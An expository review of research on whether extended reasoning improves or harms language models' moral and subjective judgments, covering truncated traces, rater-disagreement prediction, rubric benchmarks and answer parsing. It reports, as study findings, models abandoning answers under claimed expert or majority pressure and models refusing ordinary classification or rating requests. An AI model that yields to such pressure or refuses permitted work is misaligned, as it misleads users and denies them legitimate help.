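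In one experiment, two ordinary chat models, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had up to 512 tokens to reason about what was at stake before acting. Llama finished its reasoning in 90% of runs and OLMo in 8%. Without forced answers, the experiment would have had almost no usable results for OLMo.

A verdict forced in the middle of a trace may differ from the one the model would have reached at the end. Reblitz-Richardson let OLMo reason for up to 2,048 tokens on 16 scenarios, and its decision matched the one forced at 512 tokens on 12 of them. The other four changed, in both directions. Sixteen scenarios are too few to say how reliable forced answers are, but the four changes are a reason not to treat them as final verdicts.

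The interruption alone can also shift the answer. When OLMo restated the situation without moral reasoning, cutting the text short raised the probability of the norm-breaking option by 3.4 percentage points. Llama showed no clear change. Experimenters who force answers in thinking mode should therefore interrupt the comparison condition in the same way.

Raising the limit, as in Jo's second run, avoids both problems if the budget allows it. The safest ways to do this are to continue the same trace or to regenerate every answer at the higher limit. Repeating only the cut-off items at the old limit until one attempt fits would favour short traces, which may end in different verdicts from long ones.

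### Longer traces on wrong answers

To show that reasoning led a model to abandon a good answer, we need its final verdict and also a verdict from early in the reasoning or from instant mode. Much of the evidence for overthinking consists only of final verdicts and trace lengths, so it doesn't show whether the model had a good answer to begin with.

The main example on moral questions is *MM-MoralBench* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of 4,640 questions about pictures of everyday scenes in which a character speaks in a speech bubble. Models had to judge whether the behaviour was wrong, identify which moral foundation it violated, or choose what the character should say. For all three reasoning models and all three tasks, the average trace was longer on wrong answers than on right ones, by 9% to 72%. When GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking was judging whether behaviour was wrong, its trace length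 averaged 112 for correct answers and 161 for errors.

In one example, a man on a train says he will take the seat next to a woman. The benchmark counts this as not wrong, and the ordinary version of Qwen3-VL-8B gave the same answer. The thinking version alternated between innocent and predatory readings, guessed that the picture was meant to highlight a problematic attitude, and answered that the man was wrong.

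That single case looks like overthinking, since the ordinary version got it right. The averages are much weaker evidence of overthinking, because a difficult item can cause both a long trace and a wrong answer, and the model might have failed without the extra reasoning too. The lengths would look the same even if no model had ever abandoned a correct verdict.

Accuracy is more informative than length here. Only one of the three reasoning models scored below its ordinary counterpart overall, so the results do not show a general loss of accuracy.

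| Model pair | Overall | Judging right and wrong | Identifying the foundation | Choosing a response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1V-9B | −0.9 | −3.9 | +8.0 | −6.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | +5.8 | +5.7 | +8.1 | +3.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +0.3 | −2.9 | +3.9 | −0.2 |

The figures are the thinking version's score minus the ordinary version's, in percentage points. All three thinking versions were better at identifying the moral foundation, which involves applying definitions. Two of the three were worse at plain judgments of right and wrong. Reasoning may have made these two models' moral judgments worse, but differences of three or four points between separately released versions could also come from their training.

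The judges of correctness provide better evidence that reasoning can lower accuracy without truncation. Laddha and colleagues recorded how many outputs contained a readable verdict. The ordinary model Phi-4 gave one in at least 99.9% of cases at both budgets, but its accuracy fell from 89.55% with quick verdicts to 87.17% with reasoning. Missing answers cannot explain a drop that large. However, the two conditions used different prompts, and the quick prompt included an instruction to look only at the final answer, which may have helped by itself. Other judges gained accuracy from reasoning, so the effect is not general.

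Skywork AI tested the effect of second-guessing more directly by stopping its model from generating words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm", which often introduce a change of mind. Outputs became 18% shorter, and accuracy fell from 76.0% to 74.1%. If second-guessing had mostly led the model away from good answers, accuracy should have risen. The test covered academic knowledge, but the same method could also be used on moral questions. Ni and colleagues instead forced extra thinking on items where annotators disagree.

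Jo's car-wash experiment suggests another possibility, that long reasoning often changes nothing because the model has already settled on an answer. Jo used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal states, on Qwen3-8B just before it gave its recommendation. The oracle answered "walk" in 10 of the 16 cases where Qwen3-8B went on to recommend walking, and in five of the six where it recommended driving. On unrelated text, the oracle answered "walk" only 17% of the time. In the cases where Qwen3-8B correctly recommended driving, the reasoning seems to have corrected a wrong first answer. This is weak evidence, because there were only six such cases and the oracle's success depended heavily on how Jo worded the question.

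### Is it the length or the content?

Reasoning could also do harm by making a model easier to sway. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, asked nine models moral questions from ETHICS, then repeated each question with a claim that experts or most people favoured one of the answers. When GPT-4o's original answer matched the benchmark, strong pressure led it to give up that answer 34.1% of the time with brief chain-of-thought reasoning and 13.1% without. Chain-of-thought prompting raised this rate in six of the nine models and lowered it in the other three, including GPT-4o-mini, where it fell from 68.2% to 48.5%.

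Reasoning made GPT-4o more likely to change answers that matched the benchmark, but also more likely to correct those that did not. The correction rate rose from 15.3% to 31.3%.

The models also scored close to chance (50%) on the moral items before any pressure. GPT-4o matched the benchmark's labels on only 48.6% of them, and the nine models averaged 50.3%. Most ETHICS items are meant to be clear-cut, so scores this low suggest a fault in the items or in how the researchers posed them. If the labels have so little to do with the models' own views, we would expect the models to yield to pressure towards the label about as often as to pressure away from it. The result is good evidence that reasoning made most of these models easier to sway, but not that it made their moral judgments worse.

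In the traces, models rarely reach the right answer and then abandon it. Kim and Flanigan classified 250 traces from moral questions in which a model had given in to misleading pressure. In about 82% of them, the outside opinion had entered the reasoning, which never reached the answer the benchmark counts as correct. In 16%, the reasoning reached that answer, but the final verdict followed the pressure.

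When reasoning does change a moral choice, the cause might be the moral thinking or just the extra text before the answer. Comparing thinking mode with an immediate answer cannot separate these. Reblitz-Richardson separated them with a filler control. In one condition, the model reasoned about what was at stake. In the other, it restated the situation in detail without evaluating it. Both conditions had a 512-token budget and ended with the same form of forced answer.

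Compared with the filler, moral reasoning lowered the probability of the norm-breaking option by 7.7 percentage points in OLMo and 35.0 in Llama. Because most of OLMo's reasoning was cut off, Reblitz-Richardson also cut the filler short. With this stricter control, the reductions were 11.2 points in OLMo and 32.0 in Llama, so extra text alone does not explain the change. Only 64 tokens of moral reasoning lowered Llama's probability of choosing that option by 20.5 points, more than half of the full effect, while OLMo showed no clear change at that length.

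Part of the effect seems to come from drawing attention to the norm. When the filler began with a sentence naming the relevant norm, OLMo's probability of breaking it fell by 2.5 points without any reasoning, about a third of the drop with reasoning.

These results count against the idea that longer moral reasoning generally makes models do worse, at least for two small chat models with short budgets. They do not show closer agreement with people, because the standard was the model's own judgment of what Dana should do. The model normally reasoned before giving that judgment too, so it is not surprising that reasoning before acting brought its actions closer to its judgments. Reblitz-Richardson also used scenarios in which each model already leaned towards breaking the norm, which left more room for improvement than an ordinary set of moral questions would.

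### Effort requested and tokens spent

A study may report that a model ran at "high effort" or with "a budget of 8,000 tokens", but the actual amount of reasoning can differ from what was requested or allowed. A model with a limit of 8,000 tokens can stop after 50.

Reasoning length varies widely between models. In Madur's study, thinking-mode traces averaged 33 tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about 80 times that for Qwen3.5. Claude's low rate of changed verdicts therefore reflects only a sentence or two of reasoning, and we don't know what the rate would be after 2,000 tokens. Length also varies with the task. Among correct answers, InternVL3.5-8B-Thinking, which Yan and colleagues tested, wrote traces nearly eight times as long when choosing a response as when judging right and wrong.

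Sorting answers by how many tokens the model spent and comparing short traces with long ones brings back the problem with the *MM-MoralBench* averages. The model's response to each item determines the trace's length, so short traces will come mostly from easy items and long ones from hard items. The experimenter chooses the setting, so comparing settings on the same items avoids this.

Interpreting that comparison still requires token counts. If the traces in the two settings are nearly the same length, finding no difference provides little evidence about the effect of reasoning. If many traces end exactly at the limit, a lower score may reflect the limit more than the model's judgment. The average token count alone doesn't show whether many traces hit the limit, as Skywork-R1V3's long outputs illustrate, so a study also needs to report the share of answers that finished in each setting.

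## Questions without one right answer, and unclear criteria

Even when a model finishes reasoning within its token limit, the reasoning may make its answer worse if the question has no single right answer, or if nobody can say exactly what makes an answer right. Either problem can occur without the other. For example, two raters may share a clear definition of hate speech and still disagree about an ambiguous post, while a class of students may agree that one poem is better than another without being able to explain why.

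### Training that rewards a single answer

RLVR encourages a model to commit to the answer it rates most likely to be correct. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to answer A being correct and 40% to B. By those estimates, always answering A would earn a reward 60% of the time, while answering A in 60% of attempts and B in the rest would earn one only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Training therefore pushes the model towards always answering A. This does little harm in mathematics, because only one of the answers is correct.

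On a moral question, 60% of people may hold one view and 40% another. A model in the habit of settling on one answer would reason its way to the majority view and state it with confidence. It would have had no practice at concluding that people will disagree, since training never rewarded that conclusion. We would then expect reasoning models to be good at naming the majority's answer and poor at estimating how many people reject it.

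RLHF can also turn a divided opinion into a single answer, because it too trains a model to produce whatever scores highest. But human raters can prefer a reply that acknowledges both sides, while training that checks answers against a known solution can't give credit for one. How much this difference matters in practice would have to be tested.

### Predicting how people divide

In a study presented at a computational linguistics conference in March 2026, Ni and colleagues tested whether models can predict human disagreement. They gave each model a dataset's guidelines, told it to consider why raters might disagree, and asked what share of raters would say yes. Because the task is to predict other people's answers, a model could do it well and still give one-sided verdicts of its own.

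The study uses five datasets. The task in the Gab Hate Corpus is to judge whether social media posts are hate speech, and in HelpSteer2 it is to judge which of two chatbot responses is more helpful. The other three datasets come from GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments, and the task is to judge whether a comment expresses positive, negative or ambiguous emotion. None of these tasks involves judging whether an act is right or wrong, though judging hate speech comes close.

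The team drew two samples from each dataset, one of 1,000 random items and one of 200 high-disagreement items. On each high-disagreement item, the minority included at least two raters and made up between a third and a half of all raters.

The five matched pairs of R1-series and RLHF models had 8, 14, 32, 70 and 671 billion parameters. The RLHF models answered both directly and with chain-of-thought prompting.

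Variance correlation measures how well a model picks out the items that divide people. If a share p of raters says yes, the variance of their answers is p(1 − p), which is 0 when everyone agrees and 0.25 at an even split. Writing p̂ for the share that the model predicts,

VarCorr = Corr(p(1 − p), p̂(1 − p̂)),

where Corr is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation across all items. A score of 1 is perfect.

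Distributional alignment measures how far the predicted shares are from the real ones:

DistAlign = the average of |p − p̂| over all items.

Despite the name, lower is better. An invented example with three items shows how both work.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of raters saying yes (p) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Human variance, p(1 − p) | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Share the model predicts (p̂) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
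| Model variance, p̂(1 − p̂) | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Distance, \|p − p̂\| | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The variance correlation is 0.78, and the average distance is 0.10. A model that predicted 0.5, 0.2 and 0 for these items would have a perfect variance correlation, even though it would predict the wrong majority on two of them and have an average distance of 0.53. Each measure therefore detects errors that the other misses.

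Ni and colleagues report how often one setting beat another in matched comparisons. In the table, F1 measures how well a model predicts the majority's answer.

| Comparison | Distance, random items | F1, random items | Distance, high-disagreement items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model beats RLHF partner | 62% | 36% | 18% |
| RLHF model does better with chain of thought than without | 72% | 66% | 70% |
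| Reasoning model does better when made to think longer once | 65% | 47.5% | 60% |
| Reasoning model does better when made to think longer twice | 72.5% | 50% | 57.5% |

The first two rows each cover 50 comparisons, across five model sizes and five datasets, with and without a few worked examples in the prompt. On the random items, the reasoning models also did better in 40% of the comparisons on variance correlation, but the difference was not statistically significant.

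To make a model think longer, the team replaced the model's end-of-reasoning marker with the word "Wait". This rarely produced a significant improvement, but it did not make predictions worse on either set of items. We would expect worse predictions if more reasoning always pushed the model closer to a single confident answer.

### What the 18% counts

The scores for individual models show that a reasoning model won only if it beat both of its partner's settings, the direct answer and the chain of thought. Three equally good settings would each come first about a third of the time, so the baseline for the 18% is about a third, not 50%. On high-disagreement items, the reasoning models won about half of the comparisons against direct answers alone and about a fifth of those against chain-of-thought answers alone.

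So the reasoning models did not do worse than models that answered without reasoning. RLHF models with a short chain of thought had the clear advantage, and part of it may come from the prompt. For hate speech, the chain-of-thought prompt included an instruction to focus on "the clarity or ambiguity of the post's content". Ambiguity is a large part of why raters disagree. The reasoning models' prompt also mentioned ambiguity, but did not include an instruction to focus their reasoning on it.

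Cautious predictions also score well on the high-disagreement items. The human shares all lie between one third and two thirds, so a model that always answered 0.5, without reading the items, would never be off by more than 0.17. Without worked examples in the prompt, the reasoning models were off by 0.22 to 0.26 on average, depending on the dataset, and the RLHF models with chain of thought by 0.19 to 0.24. Both did worse than a fixed answer of 0.5. A smaller distance from the human shares on these items mostly shows that a model's predictions are nearer the middle, which can happen without the model recognising which items divide people.

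Predictions near 0 or 1 are more often right when people mostly agree. That may be why the reasoning models beat both of their partners' settings in 62% of the comparisons on random items.

The reasoning models also did better at naming the majority's answer. When the researchers had each model name the most likely label ten times instead of stating a share, the reasoning models won 62.5% of the F1 comparisons. On HelpSteer2, a preference task, the 70B reasoning model scored 0.751 without worked examples in the prompt, while its partner's best score, with or without them, was 0.715.

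Training on single answers could explain why models do well on majority answers and poorly on items that divide people. But so could anything else that makes a model's predictions more extreme.

### Reasoning models or copies of one

Ni and colleagues suggest that RLVR itself harms a model's ability to represent several defensible answers. They point out that chain of thought helped the RLHF models, so reasoning as such is unlikely to be the cause.

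However, only one of the five models labeled as RLVR models, the full R1, went through large-scale RLVR. The other four are smaller models trained to imitate R1's outputs, and they account for 40 of the 50 comparisons.

If RLVR caused the problem and the smaller models inherited it by imitating R1, R1 should have the problem too. On high-disagreement items, R1 beat both settings of its partner, DeepSeek-V3, in five of ten comparisons. The smaller models beat both settings of their partners in four of 40. The weakness in the main result therefore comes almost entirely from models that weren't trained with RLVR.

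This does not show that RLVR is harmless. There are only ten comparisons, and they reuse the same two models and items. R1 is also much larger than the models trained to imitate it, which could hide a harmful effect, and its training included preference rewards near the end, which could have repaired the harm. On variance correlation, R1 usually scored higher than V3 answering directly but usually lower than V3 with chain of thought.

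In the 8B pair, the researchers used a model from the Tulu 3 family as the "RLHF" model because Meta's own chat model refused to classify hate speech. The Tulu 3 project used RLVR in training, so the "RLHF" model in this pair has probably had more RLVR than the "RLVR" model.

The models also answered under slightly different settings. The reasoning models used some randomness when generating their predictions, as DeepSeek recommends, while the RLHF models used none. Randomness tends to move a single prediction further from the human share. The study is good evidence about how R1 and its imitators predict disagreement under these prompts, but it does not show what RLVR alone would do.

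Ni and colleagues looked for a cause in the reasoning by reading 40 cases from the hate speech data on which R1 and V3 had given very different predictions. Raters had disagreed about half of these posts and agreed about the other half. In 85% of the cases, R1's reasoning focused on the guideline and assumed that all raters would apply it the same way, while V3's output covered how people from different backgrounds might react. For instance, R1's reasoning did not count an attack on "the left" as aimed at a protected group, whereas V3's output included the argument that people on the left might find it offensive.

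This is the most direct evidence of the habit that single-answer training might instil. But the habit is not always a fault. In one case, no rater considered a slogan in capital letters to be hate speech. A reasoning model predicted that 30% would, which was closer than the 60% its RLHF counterpart predicted. The researchers found that RLHF models often reacted to surface features such as capitals and exclamation marks.

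The 40 cases also come from the only pair in which the reasoning model did about as well as its counterpart on high-disagreement items, so they show how R1 differs from V3 but don't explain why the smaller models did so badly.

Reasoning may not be the main obstacle to predicting disagreement. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 40 answers per comment from each of four language models on 2,000 GoEmotions comments. The models' uncertainty correlated only weakly with the human raters' uncertainty, at 0.20 to 0.24. RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model trained on the dataset's human labels, reached 0.47.

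Ni and colleagues likewise found that small models trained on thousands of human labels did better than the large ones on emotions. The order reversed on preferences, where the best large model had a variance correlation of 0.23 on HelpSteer2's random items and the best small model had 0.02. Even 0.23 is low, so either the disagreements about chatbot responses are partly noise or they are hard to predict from the text.

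### Criteria that are hard to put into words

Trying to explain their judgments can also make people judge badly. Ni and colleagues cite a 2009 paper by Loran Nordgren and Ap Dijksterhuis in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, which reported that thinking too much makes people's preferences less consistent. The usual explanation is that many judgments depend on features we notice but cannot easily name. When we have to give reasons, we choose ones that are easy to state and give them too much weight.

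Suppose a reader is comparing two stories. The first has the better plot, by two points, and the second has the better voice, by one point. She cares three times as much about voice as about plot, so the second story wins, three points to two. If she has to write down her reasons, she may find plot easy to discuss and voice hard, and end up weighting them equally. The first story then wins, two points to one, even though her taste hasn't changed.

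A reasoning model could make the same mistake, because the text it has already written influences its answer. If the trace is full of remarks about plot, the verdict is more likely to depend on plot. This would explain why the models that Fein and colleagues trained to judge stories did worse when they wrote a rationale first. It would also fit R1's reliance on the written guideline for hate speech, which contains only the criteria that someone was able to put into words.

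The comparison with people is imperfect. A person's first impression may fade as she writes down reasons, but a model still processes the original text alongside its reasoning trace. The explanation also works best for matters of taste. Chakraborty and colleagues found that reasoning raised accuracy on moral questions even when the prompt supplied no ethical theory, which would be surprising if stating reasons generally worsened moral judgment.

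HelpSteer2 is a closer test, because "helpful" is a vague criterion and the RLHF models answered the same items with and without chain of thought. When the prompt had no worked examples, chain of thought lowered F1 for the majority preference in four of the five models and left the fifth unchanged. The average fell from 0.718 to 0.677, mostly because Qwen2.5-14B dropped from 0.713 to 0.566. With worked examples in the prompt, the average was nearly the same without chain of thought (0.683) as with it (0.686).

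Chain of thought improved the models' average variance correlation on this dataset in both versions of the prompt. Without examples, the correlation rose from 0.143 to 0.177. Chain of thought seems to have made the models slightly better at spotting divisive pairs but, in one version of the prompt, worse at picking the winner. That gives the idea some support, but the loss is small for all but one model and disappears when the prompt changes.

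### Writing the criteria down

If the criteria for good moral judgment are hard to state, one option is to ask experts to write them down. *MoReBench* had 53 experts write rubrics, and a second expert reviewed each one. A text earns points for including desirable things and for avoiding undesirable ones. For example, if a rubric has criteria weighted +3, +2 and −1, a text that meets only the first earns 3 points for meeting it and 1 for avoiding the last, so it scores 4 out of 6, or 67%.

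On average, the reasoning traces of 14 models satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but 53% of those about identifying relevant considerations and 48% of those about logical process, which covers how well the text weighs considerations against each other. (The paper's text gives 41.5% for logical process, but its figures for individual models average 47.9%.) In one trace, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to connect students' reliance on an AI chess tutor with the risk that they would play worse in an upcoming tournament.

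Models that did better on four well-known tests, covering mathematics, programming, general knowledge and user preference, did not reliably score higher on *MoReBench*. The correlations ranged from −0.25 to 0.22. This fits the idea that skill at checkable problems does not carry over to moral ones. But with about 14 models, a moderate relationship could easily go undetected, and a correlation across models cannot show how reasoning affects any one of them.

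It is also unclear whether the models' scores are low, because the human standard is uncertain. The experts' own high-quality arguments averaged only 0.53 and 0.55, and the published formula doesn't make clear whether 0.53 means 53% of the available credit or, on a scale from −1 to 1, about 77%. If it means 53%, many of the models did about as well as the experts, but if it means 77%, the experts did better than all of them.

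### The reply from Zhu and Lazar

Zhu and Lazar argue that the low scores come mainly from what the benchmark asks for and how it words its criteria. They give two main pieces of evidence.

First, three leading models captured 84–89% of the experts' content when asked to write rubrics themselves. A model judge measured this on 100 dilemmas by checking whether each expert criterion matched a point in the model's rubric. Essays often leave out points the writer knows, so this is a fair objection to treating every omission as ignorance.

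However, the test barely separates strong models from weak ones. The very small Llama 3.2 3B captured 81.2%, and Llama 3.1 8B captured 86.2%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Either small models know nearly as many moral considerations as the best ones, or the judge accepted loose matches. When Zhu and Lazar compared rubrics using a numerical measure of similarity in meaning, only 53.5% of the experts' points had a close match. They warn that this measure misses matches with different wording, so the true figure may lie between 53.5% and the judge's figure.

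Longer lists also have more chances to match. In a sample of 100 dilemmas, GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 criteria per dilemma and the experts about 23. A useful control would compare an expert's rubric with a model's rubric for a different dilemma. If a generic list of moral concerns covered half of the experts' points, a figure of 85% would be much less impressive.

The second piece of evidence is that scores rose after criteria that broke the benchmark's generality rule were rewritten. Under this rule, a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 expert criteria in the public part of the benchmark and proposed new wording for those that broke the rule, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the proposals. With the new wording, the average score of 13 models rose 18.4 points, from 70.9 to 89.3.

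Some of the original criteria look too narrow. One required the answer to explain that refusing medication would leave a therapist with an unclear path forward. The new version requires only that the answer address the practical implications of refusing. A good answer would almost have to do that, but it could easily do so without mentioning the therapist's path forward.

The rewriting seems to have made the changed criteria too lenient. Three leading models averaged about 87% on the criteria that already passed the check, both before and after the rewriting. On the rewritten criteria, their average rose from 58.5% to 96.3%. If the new wording had only removed excessive detail, we might expect these criteria to end up about as hard as the others. They ended up easier, so part of the 18.4 points probably reflects a lower standard.

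GPT-5.4 was also the strictest of the three models that Zhu and Lazar tried as judges of generality. On a sample of dilemmas, all three judges rated a criterion as failing in only 23.8% of cases. Rewriting just those criteria would presumably have raised scores by less. Every judge was also a language model, so a shared bias toward model-written text could have counted against the experts' wording.

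A third comparison gives a better estimate of the effect of wording. Zhu and Lazar found 5,181 pairs in which an expert criterion and a model-written one made the same or nearly the same point, and applied both to the same answer. The answers met the experts' version 81.4% of the time and the models' version 89.4%. Among the pairs closest in meaning, the gap was four points. For criteria this similar, the experts' wording does seem to lower scores, but by closer to four to eight points than 18.

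### Listing considerations and weighing them

Zhu and Lazar divide moral reasoning into four abilities: identifying relevant facts, turning them into moral considerations, weighing those considerations, and recommending a reasonable action that follows. Writing a rubric mostly tests the first two. They acknowledge that listing considerations differs from organising them into an answer, but they treat the higher scores after rewriting as evidence that models can weigh considerations too.

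Identifying the relevant considerations is a different ability from weighing them. Two people deciding whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked may both list kindness, honesty and their own comfort. One eats it and the other politely declines, only because they give those considerations different weights.

In some of the paired criteria, a change of wording removes the requirement to weigh considerations. In one dilemma, a research leader must decide whether to retract a paper against the wishes of its first author. The expert criterion requires the answer to consider the legal consequences and explain how they affect the reasoning. The model-written criterion requires it only to acknowledge the legal risks. DeepSeek-V3.2's answer failed the first and passed the second. The model-written criterion is easier because an answer gets credit for mentioning the risk, whether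 or not the risk affected its conclusion.

Models' criteria for a good answer include connecting its reasons to its conclusion. Across 100 dilemmas and 11 models, 816 model-written criteria about this had no counterpart in the experts' rubrics, while 102 expert criteria about it had no counterpart in the models' rubrics. But writing this criterion is easier than meeting it, so a better test would change the strength of one consideration, such as how hurt the friend would be, and check whether the model's verdict shifts when people's verdicts do.

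The rubrics also narrow down where unclear criteria could do harm. If small models can list most of the considerations that experts list, those considerations are not especially hard to put into words, at least in tidy written dilemmas. It is harder to state how much each one should count in a particular case. The benchmark's weights do not settle this, because they record how important it is for an answer to mention a point, and an answer can mention every point and still give one of them too much weight.

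## How the question is put and the answer read

After a model reaches a clear verdict, the benchmark still has to extract that verdict from the model's text and score it, and reasoning can change the score without changing the judgment. Some of the reported gap, though probably not all of it, therefore comes from how researchers ask the question and record the answer. Better recording sometimes widens the gap.

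### From verdict to score

A benchmark might ask a model, "Is it acceptable to read a colleague's messages to prove that he is stealing? Answer only yes or no." The model writes an answer, a short program called a parser picks out "yes" or "no", and the benchmark compares that word with the reference label.

A benchmark's parser may fail to read a verdict that the model stated plainly. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 6,912 yes/no questions about moral dilemmas at its highest reasoning setting, and the main parsing rule could not read 2,400 of the answers. In 2,399 of these, the model gave a plain verdict but enclosed it and a full stop in formatting marks for emphasis. The same rule read every answer in instant mode. If a benchmark had counted unread answers as wrong, thinking could have appeared to lower this model's score by up to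 35 points.

Dropping the unread answers would have skewed the sample toward easier cases, as truncation does. The rule read 75% of answers on dilemmas where the model leaned clearly one way, but 54% where it was close to undecided. The error can also favour reasoning. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rule read 81% of answers in instant mode and 95% in thinking mode.

A model may also hedge. After a long trace, it might conclude that reading the messages is wrong in general but excusable here. If the prompt allows only "yes" or "no", an answer that complies leaves out the qualification. If the model includes it anyway, the parser may find no verdict. Huang's rule flagged 121 answers from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as refusals, but in 118 of them the model had discussed the question and declined to give a number.

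Real refusals cause a similar problem. Two of Huang's 20 dilemmas involve a vet, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in instant mode refused nearly all of the 480 requests to rate them. With an 8,000-token thinking budget, it refused none. It typically wrote only seven tokens of reasoning, so the setting seems to have mattered more than any thinking. At its highest reasoning setting, which Huang tested about two weeks later, the model again gave no usable ratings on the main scales for these two dilemmas. If a benchmark of these 20 dilemmas counted refusals as errors, these two could move the score by ten points in either direction.

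Finally, a model may answer the same prompt differently on another run, so a single answer may not be typical. When Huang repeated identical prompts to GPT-5.6-Luna in instant mode some days later, 86% of the answers were the same, compared with 99% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Extra answers that cost marks

The answer format may have contributed to another low score for DeepSeek-R1. *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether twelve models could supply the conclusion of a philosophical argument from its premises, or the reverse. R1 came last with an F1 score of 0.386. F1 combines precision (the share of a model's answers that are right) and recall (the share of the right answers that it found). Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, came first with 0.509.

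The prompt asked for every conclusion that the premises support, but the answer key contained only one. If a model lists five conclusions and one matches, its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.2, so

F1 = 2 × 0.2 × 1 / (0.2 + 1) = 0.33.

A model scores 1 if it gives only the matching conclusion, so one that thinks of more possibilities while reasoning could lose marks for listing them.

In a later test, Kierans and colleagues told five models how the grading worked and, where relevant, how many premises to supply. Every model improved, and the average score rose from 0.51 to 0.58. R1 was not among the five, so nobody knows whether the new instructions would have moved it out of last place. GPT-5.1 still led by about 0.09, so format did not account for all the differences between the models. That lead is uncertain because the model that graded the answers agreed only moderately with a human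 grader (κ of about 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

### The most likely rating and the average rating

When a language model gives a rating from 1 to 5, it assigns a probability to each number before it writes one. The mode readout records only the most probable number. The mean readout multiplies each number by its probability and adds up the results.

In this invented example, a model judge rates two responses.

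| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 4 | 4.10 |
| Response B | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.30 |

The responses tie when scored by the mode of the judge's score distribution, but A wins comfortably when scored by the mean, because the judge assigned some probability to a 5 for A and to a 3 for B.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the two readouts on pairs of responses with a known human preference. They used four ordinary models as judges, with and without a prompt to explain briefly before judging. The judges scored each response separately from 1 to 9, scored both in one prompt, or simply named the better one. The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 cases. (These cases reuse the same four judges and five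 sets of pairs, so they are not 120 independent tests.)

Much of the mean's advantage over the mode comes from ties. When GPT-4o scored responses separately without explaining, the two responses had the same mode in 17% of the nearly 3,000 pairs in the RewardBench benchmark. In 72% of those tied pairs, the right response had the higher mean.

With the mean readout, judges did better without chain of thought than with it in 30 of 40 cases. The table gives RewardBench accuracy when the judges scored each response separately.

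| Judge | Readout | With chain of thought | Without | Effect of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Mode | 85.1% | 84.0% | +1.1 |
| GPT-4o | Mean | 87.4% | 88.0% | −0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mode | 69.6% | 72.2% | −2.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mean | 72.7% | 79.3% | −6.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Mode | 60.4% | 62.7% | −2.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Mean | 63.8% | 72.1% | −8.3 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | Mode | 64.3% | 66.0% | −1.7 |
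| Prometheus-2-7B | Mean | 64.6% | 75.2% | −10.6 |

For GPT-4o, reasoning appears to help with one readout and hurt with the other, although both differences are small. For the three smaller judges, the loss from reasoning is larger with the better readout. Recording only the written score, as is usual, therefore hides an advantage these judges have when they answer immediately.

Chain of thought usually did help when the judges only had to name the better response, except for GPT-4o on RewardBench. When its answers were read by the mean, Prometheus-2-7B agreed with people on 75.4% of the pairs in a second benchmark, MT-Bench, with chain of thought and on 33.4% without it, which is worse than guessing. None of the four judges was a reasoning model.

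### How writing out reasons narrows the probabilities

Wang and colleagues think that chain of thought harms scoring because the judge commits to one line of reasoning. On RewardBench, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.103 without chain of thought and 0.039 with it.

Suppose a judge could write two different rationales about a response. In 60% of attempts, it concentrates on the response's accuracy and then gives a 4. In the other 40%, it concentrates on the dull style and gives a 2. Across all attempts, the probability of each rating is

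P(rating) = sum over rationales of P(rationale) × P(rating, given that rationale).

The average rating is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2. But once the judge has written about accuracy, the probability of a 4 is close to 1, so the mean readout is about 4. The remaining uncertainty is over which rationale the judge writes, and a readout taken after one rationale doesn't measure it.

An experimenter can recover the judge's uncertainty by having the judge write many rationales and averaging the ratings. Wang and colleagues used one rationale per judgment, which the model produced by always taking its most likely next token. Their study therefore compares a whole distribution with a single rationale, and doesn't show how well reasoning would do if ratings were averaged over many rationales.

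On moral questions that divide people, narrower probabilities could make a model's answers look more one-sided than its reasoning would be over many attempts.

### Asking for a probability and counting answers

Many commercial models do not provide token probabilities, which leaves two ways to estimate how likely a model is to give a particular verdict. The experimenter can ask the model to state the probability ("How likely are you to call this acceptable?"), or ask for a verdict many times and count how often each one appears.

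Counting answers over repeated attempts captures the variation between reasoning traces, but the result is noisy with few attempts. If a model calls an act acceptable with probability p, the standard error of the share of "acceptable" answers in n attempts is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.6, that is 0.15 with ten attempts, 0.09 with 32 and 0.05 with 100. Long traces make a hundred attempts expensive, so researchers are tempted to use fewer attempts in thinking mode than in instant mode.

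Asking a model to state a probability takes only one call, but the number may not match how often the model gives that answer. A model could write "60%" every time it is asked for a probability and still answer "acceptable" in all of 100 attempts when asked for a verdict. The wording of the question also matters, because "60%" could be the model's confidence that the action is acceptable, its estimate of how many people would agree, or a rating of how close the case is to being clearly acceptable.

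How the answer was read may have affected which models looked better in the study by Ni and colleagues. The reasoning models usually did worse at predicting the majority's answer when the models stated a share of raters, but usually did better when they named the most likely answer ten times. The two results do not cover exactly the same comparisons, so the method of reading the answer may not explain the whole difference.

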